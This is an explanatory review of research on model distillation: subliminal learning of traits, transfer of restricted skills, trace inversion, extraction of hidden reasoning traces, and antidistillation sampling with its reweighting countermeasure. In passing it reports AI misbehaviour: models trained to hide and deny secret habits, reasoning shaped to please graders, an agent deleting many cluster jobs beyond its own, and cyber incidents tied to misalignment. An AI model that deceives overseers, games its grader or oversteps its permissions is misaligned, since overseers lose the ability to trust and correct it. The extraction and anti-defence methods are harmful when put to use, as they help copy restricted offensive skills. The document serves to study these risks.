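The experiment resembles a commercial restriction in that the model that writes the permitted answers still has the restricted skill. Fable's classifiers block certain answers but leave the model's hacking skill intact. Lee and colleagues' suppressed teacher also still had its Korean, as its quick recovery shows. Little of this hidden ability passed to the randomly initialised students. But other experiments have found that a teacher's hidden properties can pass to a student through unrelated answers, especially when the two models start from the same weights.

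### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, a second copy of the same model began to name owls as its favourite animal, although the training data contained no mention of owls.

The effect depended on the starting model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model but did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share their initial weights but were trained differently afterward.

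Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, it shows that under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified case makes the idea clear. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $d$ to those weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some unrelated prompts respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

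$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$d\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared number can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Usually it moves slightly closer, and it may pick up traits unrelated to the prompts. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because the same change $d$ would have a different effect there. The formula also guarantees only the direction of the movement. If the trait barely affects the outputs on the chosen prompts, the student barely moves.

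Tang and colleagues tested how strict the condition is, mainly using Pythia, a family of small research models. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows the share of runs in which the student was more likely than any control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the typical increase in probability in those runs.

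| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually small or absent. Even between two models with the same initial weights, much less transferred after separate pretraining runs. Claude and a rival's model share neither initial weights nor a pretraining run.

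Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In that setting, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An imitator who buys ordinary text does not get those probabilities.

The imitator's training method may reduce the effect further. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is typically absent when training adjusts all of the student's weights, but can be strong with low-rank adaptation. Tang and colleagues, however, did see it in a Pythia model with all weights adjusted.

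### Can a skill pass this way?

A fondness for owls is very different from the ability to break into a server, and the student may not even acquire the fondness. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) finds that the student mostly picks up the concept, such as cats, and that it hardly matters whether the teacher's preference is for or against them.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had this teacher answer general instructions and removed anything about spelling or counting. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, reached 59.8% after training on 11,000 of the remaining answers, which closed 48% of the gap between the original model and the teacher. In a more ordinary training set-up, the student reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the original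 model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

A student can learn a skill from a teacher's answers on other subjects, at least when it already has a weak form of that skill. A new skill was harder to transfer. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no model could have encountered in earlier training. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher learned the right answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation. It reached 38% only when its training also included the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A simple linear formula explained 27%.

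This resembles the distinction between elicitation and creation in the chemistry experiment. Sampled text strengthened a skill the student partly had but did not give it one it lacked.

The skill also did not pass to a different model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

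*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found a similar limit for complicated traits. Its first aim, the "incrimination" of the title, was to expose what a model is hiding by questioning a student distilled from it. The researchers used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a secret habit that it was trained to deny, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They collected these models' answers to ordinary requests and trained fresh copies of Llama on them, using the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

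When a prompt pressed the models to state their goals, the teachers admitted their habits in 22% of answers on average. The students did so in 65%, counting each student's best point during training. Removing the answers that openly showed the habit made no significant difference in a separate test with text alone. Llama 3.1 70B, a student that shared only the pretrained base with its teachers, reached 63%. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different base, reached 18%, though its much smaller size may explain part of the drop.

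Prasanna and colleagues' students learned something the teacher was concealing, while Lee and colleagues' students did not. The experiments differ in several ways, but the starting weights probably explain much of the difference in results. Lee and colleagues started their students from random weights, while Prasanna and colleagues started theirs from the same model the teacher was made from.

Most imitators, then, should gain little skill this way, because they don't have the starting weights of Claude or GPT. This channel probably also doesn't explain Anthropic's claim that dangerous capabilities pass through unrelated exchanges. The exception would be if a company published a model's weights and sold a more skilled version with some answers blocked. An imitator could train the public version on the permitted answers, and the letter-counting result suggests that the public version might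 learn part of the blocked skill.

### Attitudes to harm in science answers

Attitudes pass between different models more easily through ordinary answers than through numbers, which contain less information. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people to meet an operational goal, and another to avoid that risk. On ManagerBench, a test of such decisions, the first avoided harm in 25% of cases and the second in 56%. Their scores on science questions stayed about the same.

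Both teachers then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so the two training sets covered the same questions and contained only correct answers. They trained three smaller models on each set and tested them on ManagerBench.

| Student | Before distillation | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
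|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 59% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 19% | 34% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 28% | 52% |

The last two columns are the ones to compare, because even the harm-accepting teacher made two of the students slightly more careful than before. The columns differ by 15 to 28 points, even though Ministral and Granite come from different companies than the teacher. The students learned the science about equally well from either teacher. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 37% to between 56% and 58% on questions it had not seen.

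The effect was less consistent when the teacher was a Mistral model. The gap shrank to six points for Ministral and almost disappeared for Granite. Attitudes to harm also did not carry over to every kind of safety behaviour. The students' compliance with openly harmful requests followed no consistent pattern.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of the words and symbols in the answers, those where the other teacher would have written something different. Leaving these out of the training loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce it. The attitude also persisted when another model paraphrased all the answers.

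This shows that a subject filter can't control everything an imitator's student picks up. But it is weak evidence that a restricted skill passes to students in the same way, because every student could already choose the safer of two options, which requires no new knowledge. A student that lacks a skill may not learn it from a teacher's outputs on unrelated subjects.

### Keeping the skill and losing the trait

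In the second half of their study, Prasanna and colleagues tried to pass on a skill without an unwanted trait. They instructed the teacher, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, to love a particular animal. The student was Llama 3.3 70B. The training data was 60% general chat and 40% olympiad mathematics, with no answers that mentioned the animal. The mathematics alone did not pass on much of the preference, so the chat was needed to pass it on. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also reports that prompts from a narrow field, medicine, passed on a preference less well than random numbers and gibberish did.

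Before distillation, Llama solved 40% of the test problems and named the teacher's animal about 1% of the time. The table shows the results for several changes to the training data.

| Change to the data | Mathematics | Names the animal |
|---|---:|---:|
| None: 16,000 examples, each used once | 77% | 34% |
| 1,000 examples, each used 16 times | about the same | 2% |
| Questions paraphrased | 78% | 22% |
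| Answers paraphrased in sections | 73% | 11% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 53% | 5% |

Telling the student during training that it loved the animal, then dropping that instruction for the test, also suppressed the trait and kept the skill. This method worked well only when the instruction named the trait precisely. Replacing some of the teacher's data with the student's own answers reduced both the trait and the skill.

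The skill was robust because the solutions showed it openly, whereas the preference depended on incidental features of the wording. An imitator can therefore discard a teacher's quirks and keep the skill. A developer would struggle to limit learning by limiting the number of answers, because a thousand examples, only about 400 of them mathematics, brought the same improvement as 16,000.

Much of that improvement was probably elicitation. Llama had already learned a lot of mathematics, and during training it learned to write long solutions and correct its own mistakes, as the teacher did. About 15% of the measured gain came from putting answers in the required format.

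Paraphrasing whole answers was the only change to the wording that removed much of the skill, and the student kept 13 of the 37 points gained. Llama itself, the weaker model, did the paraphrasing, and it often made long solutions much shorter. When Llama paraphrased the same solutions one section at a time, which limited the shortening, the student kept 33 of the 37 points.

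## Showing a summary in place of the model's reasoning

Llama's paraphrases of whole solutions removed much of the mathematical skill, probably because they also shortened the solutions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shorten reasoning on purpose, by giving customers only the final answer and a summary of the model's full reasoning trace. This is the most widely deployed output restriction, and it covers every subject.

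Hiding the reasoning trace could also make a task restriction more effective. If a student model learns less from each permitted answer, it picks up less of the restricted skill from related subjects.

### What goes and what has to stay

When Jiang removed the intermediate steps from a teacher model's answers, the model's mathematics score fell sharply. A provider that only hides the reasoning trace avoids this drop, because the model still reasons at full length before it answers.

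*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) estimates how much text OpenAI hides with GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens, so it reports how many the model used. A typical summary had 592 tokens, and the trace was about 4.2 times as long, or roughly 2,500 tokens.

One of their examples asks for the number $k$ that makes two combinations of vectors parallel. GPT-5.4 mini's summary gives a vague plan without figures: work out both combinations, set up a proportion and solve it. The final answer shows the whole calculation, ending in $k=-1/3$, because a customer who asks for a solution usually wants to see the steps. In a case like this, the provider can hide false starts, checks and the reasons for choosing a method, but not the method. The provider hides much more when the final answer is only a number.

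### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Some developers publish their models' full reasoning traces, as DeepSeek does with R1. Zhang and colleagues used traces from such a model to train another model to expand a problem, a summary and an answer into a plausible trace. They then applied this "trace inversion" model to the outputs of a teacher model whose reasoning is hidden, and trained a student on each invented trace followed by the teacher's real answer. The invented trace can differ from the hidden one as long as it leads sensibly to the answer.

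A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what such a reconstruction can contain:

$$I(T;\hat{T}\mid X)\;\le\; I(T;B,Y\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $T$ the hidden trace, $B$ the summary, $Y$ the answer and $\hat{T}$ the reconstruction. $I(\cdot\,;\cdot\mid X)$ measures how much someone who already knows the prompt can learn about one text from another. The reconstruction can't contain more information about the hidden trace than the summary and answer do, so everything else in it comes from the imitator's own models. Those models can probably fill in the algebra if the summary mentions a substitution, but when the teacher's decisive idea is in neither the summary nor the answer, they have to produce it without that help.

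Zhang and colleagues first treated R1 as the teacher, because they could compare the reconstructions with its real traces. R1 doesn't normally provide summaries, so another model wrote them. The helper was a far weaker relative of R1 with 1.5 billion weights. It solved 32.6% of JEEBench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam, while R1 solved 87.1%. The researchers trained the inversion model on 10,000 problems and the student on another 10,000.

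The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, or 81% of the length of the real ones. To compare the wording, the researchers used a score called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that also occur in the real trace, and $R$ is the share of the real trace's tokens that also occur in the reconstruction. A reconstruction with $P=60\%$ and $R=47\%$ would score about 53%, which was the average score. Some of this overlap is expected, because two solutions to the same problem share many words and symbols. Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers trained to do the inversion, scored 35% before this training. When they trained it on R1's own traces instead of the helper's, it scored 64%. None of these figures measures whether the reconstructed steps are correct.

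What a student model learns is the more important test. The student was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 28.3% of JEEBench before further training. The last column shows how much of the gap between the student and R1 each kind of training text closed.

| Training text | JEEBench | Gap recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| R1's answers | 21.6% | −11% |
| R1's answers with summaries | 24.0% | −7% |
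| The weak helper's own traces and answers | 19.7% | −15% |
| Traces rebuilt from R1's answers | 29.7% | 2% |
| Traces rebuilt from R1's answers and summaries | 36.3% | 14% |
| R1's real traces | 43.7% | 26% |

A passive imitator would have made its student worse, but trace inversion recovered about half the benefit of R1's real traces. The helper's own traces also made the student worse, so the gain must have come partly from R1's answers and summaries.

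Most of that contribution depended on the summaries. Without them, the student gained 1.4 points, which could easily be chance, so returning answers alone would have stopped nearly all the learning in this test. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the inversion model on R1's own traces, the student reached 33.2% even without summaries. This fits the inequality above, because an imitator with a better helper needs less information from the teacher.

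### The same method on a commercial model

Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, with its real summaries. The table shows results on JEEBench and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Training text for Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
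| The weak helper's own traces and answers | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Rebuilt traces, weak helper | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Rebuilt traces, R1 as helper | 76.0% | 43.7% |

The student scored 1.6% on JEEBench and 19.8% on MATH500 when trained on answers and summaries, and 43.7% and 76.0% when trained with trace inversion. These differences greatly overstate what the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini, because much of each comes from the summaries having made the student much worse. Compared with the student before any of this training, trace inversion gained 15.4 points on JEEBench and 4.8 on MATH500.

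The imitator could have made most of those gains without GPT-5.4 mini. A student trained directly on R1's traces did as well on JEEBench as one trained on the rebuilt traces, and only 3.8 points worse on MATH500. Llama 3.1 8B, the other student that Zhang and colleagues tested, did better on both tests with R1's own traces. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these problems, so using GPT-5.4 mini could add little.

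The results with the weak helper are better evidence that hidden reasoning leaks through answers. The rebuilt traces beat the helper's own traces by 10 points on MATH500 and 12 on JEEBench, and most of that difference can only have come from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs. But the student finished only two to three points above its starting score, and on JEEBench it closed 6% of the gap to GPT-5.4 mini.

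A laboratory that distils a frontier model has both a strong helper (its own latest model) and a teacher that is clearly better. Neither version of the experiment reproduces this combination. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any helper the imitator has. This is plausible, but the inequality suggests that such a teacher's best ideas are also the hardest to reconstruct.

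With R1 as the helper, increasing the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's score on MATH500 from 67.0% to 80.8% and its score on JEEBench from 38.8% to 44.5%. Collecting 10,000 answers with summaries cost $173. A fair comparison would also give the control student more of R1's traces, since some of the improvement may come from training on more text.

It is unclear why GPT-5.4 mini's real summaries did so much harm. The summaries in the R1 experiment had a similar length and style, yet the student trained on them lost only about four points on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether OpenAI writes its summaries to hinder distillation. If it does, this works only against an imitator who never tests the student, because one who does can avoid nearly all the damage by leaving the summaries out.

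On programming, however, the rebuilt traces from GPT-5.4 mini improved neither student's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of demanding coding problems, perhaps because the traces imitated mathematical reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on the code alone, without the rebuilt reasoning, its score on short Python tasks rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. Jiang had also found that students learn short programs well without any explanation. Hiding the trace therefore probably does little to stop a student from learning to write short code, but it may do more when the code takes long planning.

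### Exact traces and security skills

In November, OpenAI argued that protecting exact reasoning traces is important for cyber safety. It had trained student models on coding and defensive security work, which a cybersecurity restriction would mostly permit. O'Shei reports that students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, after supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI is concerned that such permitted work also teaches skills useful for attacks.

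This result supports hiding traces, but O'Shei reports neither the students' sizes nor the margin between them, so the benefit could be small or large. O'Shei also doesn't say whether the tests covered attack as well as defence. Summaries are an easy baseline to beat, since in the GPT-5.4 mini experiment a student trained on them did worse than one with no training at all. A capable imitator would first rebuild full traces from the summaries, so a student trained on rebuilt traces would be a better comparison. Further training can also change the result, since Javaheri and colleagues found that easily obtained data worked as well as full hidden traces after reinforcement learning.

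### Anthropic's test on its own transcripts

Anthropic tested its protection on transcripts from its commercial service and published the results in its *Risk Report* (2026). Using these transcripts makes the test more realistic than the experiments on exam problems. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company counts a distillation attack as successful if the imitator collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and those transcripts produce a real improvement on long practical tasks in coding, offensive cybersecurity or biology.

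The volume condition is easy to meet. Zhang and colleagues collected that many answers from GPT-5.4 mini for less than $200, although transcripts of a frontier model's long tasks would cost much more. The protection therefore has to make each transcript less useful, and Anthropic does this in two ways. Since Claude Opus 4, it has shown a summary of the reasoning by default. With Fable 5, it also began rewriting connector text, the comments a model makes between tool calls. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces each comment of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

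An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, often does part of its reasoning in connector text. It may explain there why a test failed and what it will try next. If the provider hid only the formal trace, an imitator could still collect these explanations in order, along with every command and its result.

To measure the effect, Anthropic fine-tuned base models, which have had only pretraining, on production transcripts. These models improved clearly less on coding and cybersecurity with the protections in place than without them, while the results in biology were mixed. The blog post gives no figures. Biology may differ because it depends more on facts, which remain in the answers, while coding and hacking depend more on deciding what to try next.

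These results are more useful evidence about task restrictions than the fall in extracted tokens that Anthropic announced in October, because they measure what students learned. They also cover cybersecurity, one of the subjects that Fable restricts. But the report describes students that trained directly on the protected transcripts, as a passive imitator's would. The results don't show how much an imitator could recover by rebuilding the missing reasoning, and the report calls the protections "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. A bug also weakened the rewriting of connector text on one part of the service for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

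### How well do the traces stay hidden?

Researchers have extracted hidden reasoning traces from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a large-scale campaign by imitators to extract protected reasoning. The campaign began no later than the first week of July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models until the models reproduced the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

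OpenAI has since trained its models to resist such attempts and added classifiers that look for leaks. According to O'Shei, the classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools, since reasoning could leak there too. If a customer edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed it. These measures reduced extraction of reasoning from earlier in a conversation from 54.0% to 0.2% in OpenAI's test.

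DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a news brief labelled as machine-written, also reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If both pairs of figures are right, an imitator would now target reasoning about the current request. At a success rate $p$, each success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the easiest route used to take about two attempts per trace and now takes about 111. That is 60 times as many, compared with 270 times if we considered only the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%.

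DoNews also reports that the test used six attack models, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes the 54.0% and 0.2% as averages, so one attack may have worked much better than the rest. If the other five never succeeded, it would have succeeded 1.2% of the time, and imitators would soon concentrate on it. Even 1.2% would be a very large improvement on 54%, though, and an account that fails about 80 times for each success is much easier to detect.

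Even hiding the reasoning traces perfectly would deny an imitator only the benefit that real traces add over rebuilt ones. In the R1 experiment, real traces closed 26% of the gap and rebuilt traces closed 14%, so an imitator who knew how to rebuild them would have lost about half of the benefit. These figures come from one small student model and one exam, and the share could be quite different for a frontier model on long tasks.

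### What users lose

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise agents. The first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its trace. A customer who sees only a summary may not find out until the agent has done damage that reading the trace might have helped them prevent.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident at the company in which an agent working on a sensitive computing cluster deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it had no monitoring record of what the agent did. A summary of the agent's reasoning might have been enough to settle the question, if the summarising model had kept the relevant sentence. A customer reading a summary can't check whether it leaves out such a sentence.

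Paraphrasing connector text makes this worse, because people watching an agent work rely on its comments to follow what it is doing. They can still see its commands and the files it changes, which show what it did but often not why.

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning because a trace may contain material that the model left out of its answer, and because rivals can use the trace to copy the model's skills. The research that Schneier quotes supports the first concern, since it found hazardous information in hidden reasoning even when the visible answer refused the request. If providers showed full traces, a task restriction could fail because the forbidden material appeared in the reasoning despite the refusal.

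In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz would like more visibility into what a model is doing, but thinks users will have to settle for less, including shortened connector text, because providers need to prevent distillation. Even full traces are an imperfect check, because a model whose reasoning influences its reward during training can learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader instead of reasoning that reflects what it is doing. Anthropic disclosed that reasoning had accidentally influenced the reward in an estimated 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

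The provider can still read the full trace and could watch for problems on the customer's behalf. Customers would then have to trust the provider's monitoring, which may be sparse. Anthropic checks much of its own internal agent traffic, but one of its monitors samples only 0.2% of some kinds of that traffic. According to the blog post on the Risk Report, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at that rate.

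## Antidistillation sampling: answers altered to mislead a student

Antidistillation sampling keeps the full reasoning trace, rather than a summary that omits most of it, but changes some of the words so that a student trained on the trace gets worse at a task the developer has chosen. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Antidistillation Sampling*, and several later defences use it as a baseline.

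The method looks well suited to task restrictions because the developer picks the task. A company that sells programming help can't refuse ordinary programming questions, but it could perhaps word its answers so that a student learns little about hacking from them.

### How the teacher chooses each word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities before the draw. The developer can't see the imitator's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

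The developer first collects worked solutions to the task it wants to protect. The proxy's loss on them is $\ell(\theta_P)$, where $\theta_P$ is the proxy's weights, and a low loss means that the proxy is good at the task. Now suppose the proxy trains for one small step on a candidate token $x_{t+1}$ that follows the text $x_{1:t}$. The step makes that token more probable, and it also changes the loss on the protected task, by an amount proportional to

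$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\left\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_P),\;\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\right\rangle$$

Here $\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ is the direction of weight change that raises the task loss fastest, and the other gradient is the direction that raises the token's probability fastest. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is the sum of the two gradients' entry-by-entry products. Training on the token makes the proxy worse at the task if $\Delta$ is positive and better if it is negative.

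Computing $\Delta$ this way would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues avoid this by reading the product the other way round. It also equals the rate at which the token's log-probability rises as the proxy's weights move towards a higher task loss. So the developer computes $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once and makes two copies of the proxy, one nudged to be slightly worse at the task and one nudged to be slightly better. It then compares their predictions:

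$$\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

The size of the nudge, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 in the experiments. Running each copy once gives $\hat\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary. The harmful tokens are those that the worse copy finds more likely than the better copy does. (The algorithm printed in the paper compares the worse copy with the unaltered proxy instead, which gives nearly the same result when $\epsilon$ is small.)

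The teacher then picks token $w$ as its next one with probability

$$\frac{p(w\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)^{1/\tau}\;e^{\lambda\hat\Delta(w\mid x_{1:t})}}{Z}$$

where $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights, the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the draw is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength of the defence is $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the teacher writes as usual.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose only two tokens can come next, and the teacher gives "so" 80% and "anyway" 20%. The worse copy of the proxy gives "so" 49% and "anyway" 51%, and the better copy gives the reverse. Then

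$$\hat\Delta(\text{so})=\frac{\ln 0.49-\ln 0.51}{0.02}\approx-2,\qquad \hat\Delta(\text{anyway})\approx+2$$

With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, "so" gets a weight of $0.8\times e^{-0.5}\approx0.485$ and "anyway" gets $0.2\times e^{0.5}\approx0.330$. Dividing each weight by their sum changes the probabilities from 80% and 20% to about 60% and 40%. At $\lambda=0.5$ the probabilities become 35% and 65%, so the teacher usually writes the word that was originally less likely.

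If the teacher had given "anyway" a probability of only 0.1%, the milder setting would have raised it to about 0.3%. A weak defence therefore changes words mostly where the teacher had several acceptable choices. One such change has almost no effect on a student, but the student trains on millions of tokens, and the changes all push it in the same direction.

### The results of 2025

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight teacher distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, both with 3 billion weights. The developer's guess about the student's family was therefore wrong, as it might well be in practice. For comparison, the researchers degraded the teacher by raising its temperature, which makes its text more random.

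On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's score by the same amount did not lower the student's. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student 52%. When each method lowered the teacher's score by about four points, the student still scored 52% with the higher temperature but as low as 40% with antidistillation sampling.

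During training, the student's loss on the altered traces fell as usual while its loss on clean solutions rose, so an imitator who watched only the training loss would have noticed nothing wrong. Random changes of the same size gave less protection, which is evidence that the gradient term contributed to it.

The teacher's score understates what users lose, because the researchers prompted the teacher for a final answer after each trace and graded only that. One altered trace, from a setting where the teacher scored about 71%, begins by repeating the word "fiber", then declines to help with sales calculations before solving the problem correctly. The example from a milder setting, where the teacher scored 82%, is readable apart from an arithmetic error and some odd sentences near the end. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check each step, and the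 defended traces scored clearly worse than ordinary ones.

The defence also takes a lot of computation, since both copies of the proxy have to process every token. Savani and colleagues estimated that this doubled the computation with a proxy about half the teacher's size. Allouah and colleagues measured 2.9 times the usual generation time on GSM8K and almost four times on MATH, a set of competition problems. A smaller proxy would need less computation, but the strength $\lambda$ has to be set again for each proxy. When Allouah and colleagues halved the proxy's size and kept $\lambda$ the same, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% to 21%, and roughly halving $\lambda$ restored it.

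### Aiming the defence at one task

The protected task enters the formula only through $g$. A developer could compute $g$ on solutions to hacking challenges, use it for some requests and set $\lambda$ to zero for all others.

The developer could apply the defence to the restricted subject itself, instead of using a refusal or a fallback. Security professionals would then get worse answers, and unless the developer told them, the same objections would apply as those raised against Fable 5's hidden restriction, because the degradation would be silent.

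A more interesting use would be to alter permitted answers in a neighbouring subject, where the chemistry experiment found most of the leak. To keep a student from learning to hack, the developer would alter ordinary programming answers using the gradient for hacking. The two skills overlap, so the student would probably get worse at both. The developer would not mind that, and it would not affect honest users, who don't train models on the answers. They would still get odd wording and slower service, now in one of the company's most important products.

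The experiments don't show how well this would work. Savani and colleagues tested each student only on the kind of task they had set out to protect, so we can't tell how selective the harm is. They also didn't alter answers on one subject to protect another. If the wording of a programming answer makes little difference to a student's hacking skill, $\hat\Delta$ will be close to zero for most tokens, and the developer will need a high $\lambda$ to have any effect, but a high $\lambda$ produces nonsense.

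### Students that reweight the answers

Allouah and colleagues showed that an imitator can use the same mathematics in reverse. The student gives each trace $y$, written in answer to a prompt $x$, a value

$$v(x,y)=-\left\langle\nabla\mathcal L(\theta),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{stu}}(y\mid x;\theta)\right\rangle$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the student's loss on a set of clean solutions and $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the probability it gives to the trace. This is the term from the defence with its sign reversed. The imitator also has an advantage here, because it can compute the value on the real student instead of a proxy. It then trains as usual, but gives each trace in a batch a weight proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly it favours the useful ones.

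In the idealised version of their model, the defence multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-\lambda v}$ and the student multiplies it by $e^{\eta v}$. The student therefore learns from

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the undefended teacher. If the imitator sets $\eta$ equal to $\lambda$, the defence cancels out. Real cancellation is only partial, since the proxy and the student differ and no weighting can bring back a good answer that the teacher never wrote.

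The table gives the results for both mathematics tests. It includes a cheaper defence that Allouah and colleagues designed, product of experts.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
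| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

On both GSM8K and MATH, reweighting recovered roughly three quarters of the accuracy the student had seemed to lose because of antidistillation sampling. The MATH figures are noisy, with standard errors of about one point on a six-point effect. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling still lowered the student's accuracy by about five points after reweighting, but it also lowered the teacher's by about five.

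Product of experts mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weak proxy:

$$p(\cdot)\;\propto\;p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot)^{1-\gamma}\;p_{\text{proxy}}(\cdot)^{\gamma}$$

This steers the teacher away from tokens that it considers much more likely than the proxy does. In the example above, if the proxy is undecided between the two words and $\gamma$ is 0.65, the probability of "so" falls from 80% to 62%. The formula doesn't refer to any task, so a developer could aim it at hacking only by finding a proxy that was good at everything except hacking. The method is in effect a partial fallback, because each word comes from a blend of a strong model and a weak one. Its traces were easier to follow than those from antidistillation sampling.

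Reweighting requires the imitator to have clean solutions for computing $\nabla\mathcal L$, a requirement that is easy to overlook in school mathematics. Allouah and colleagues set aside more than 2,000 problems for this purpose. A laboratory could get solutions to hacking challenges from another model, as Zhipu did, and test them by running them, but there is no such test for advice on which research idea to pursue.

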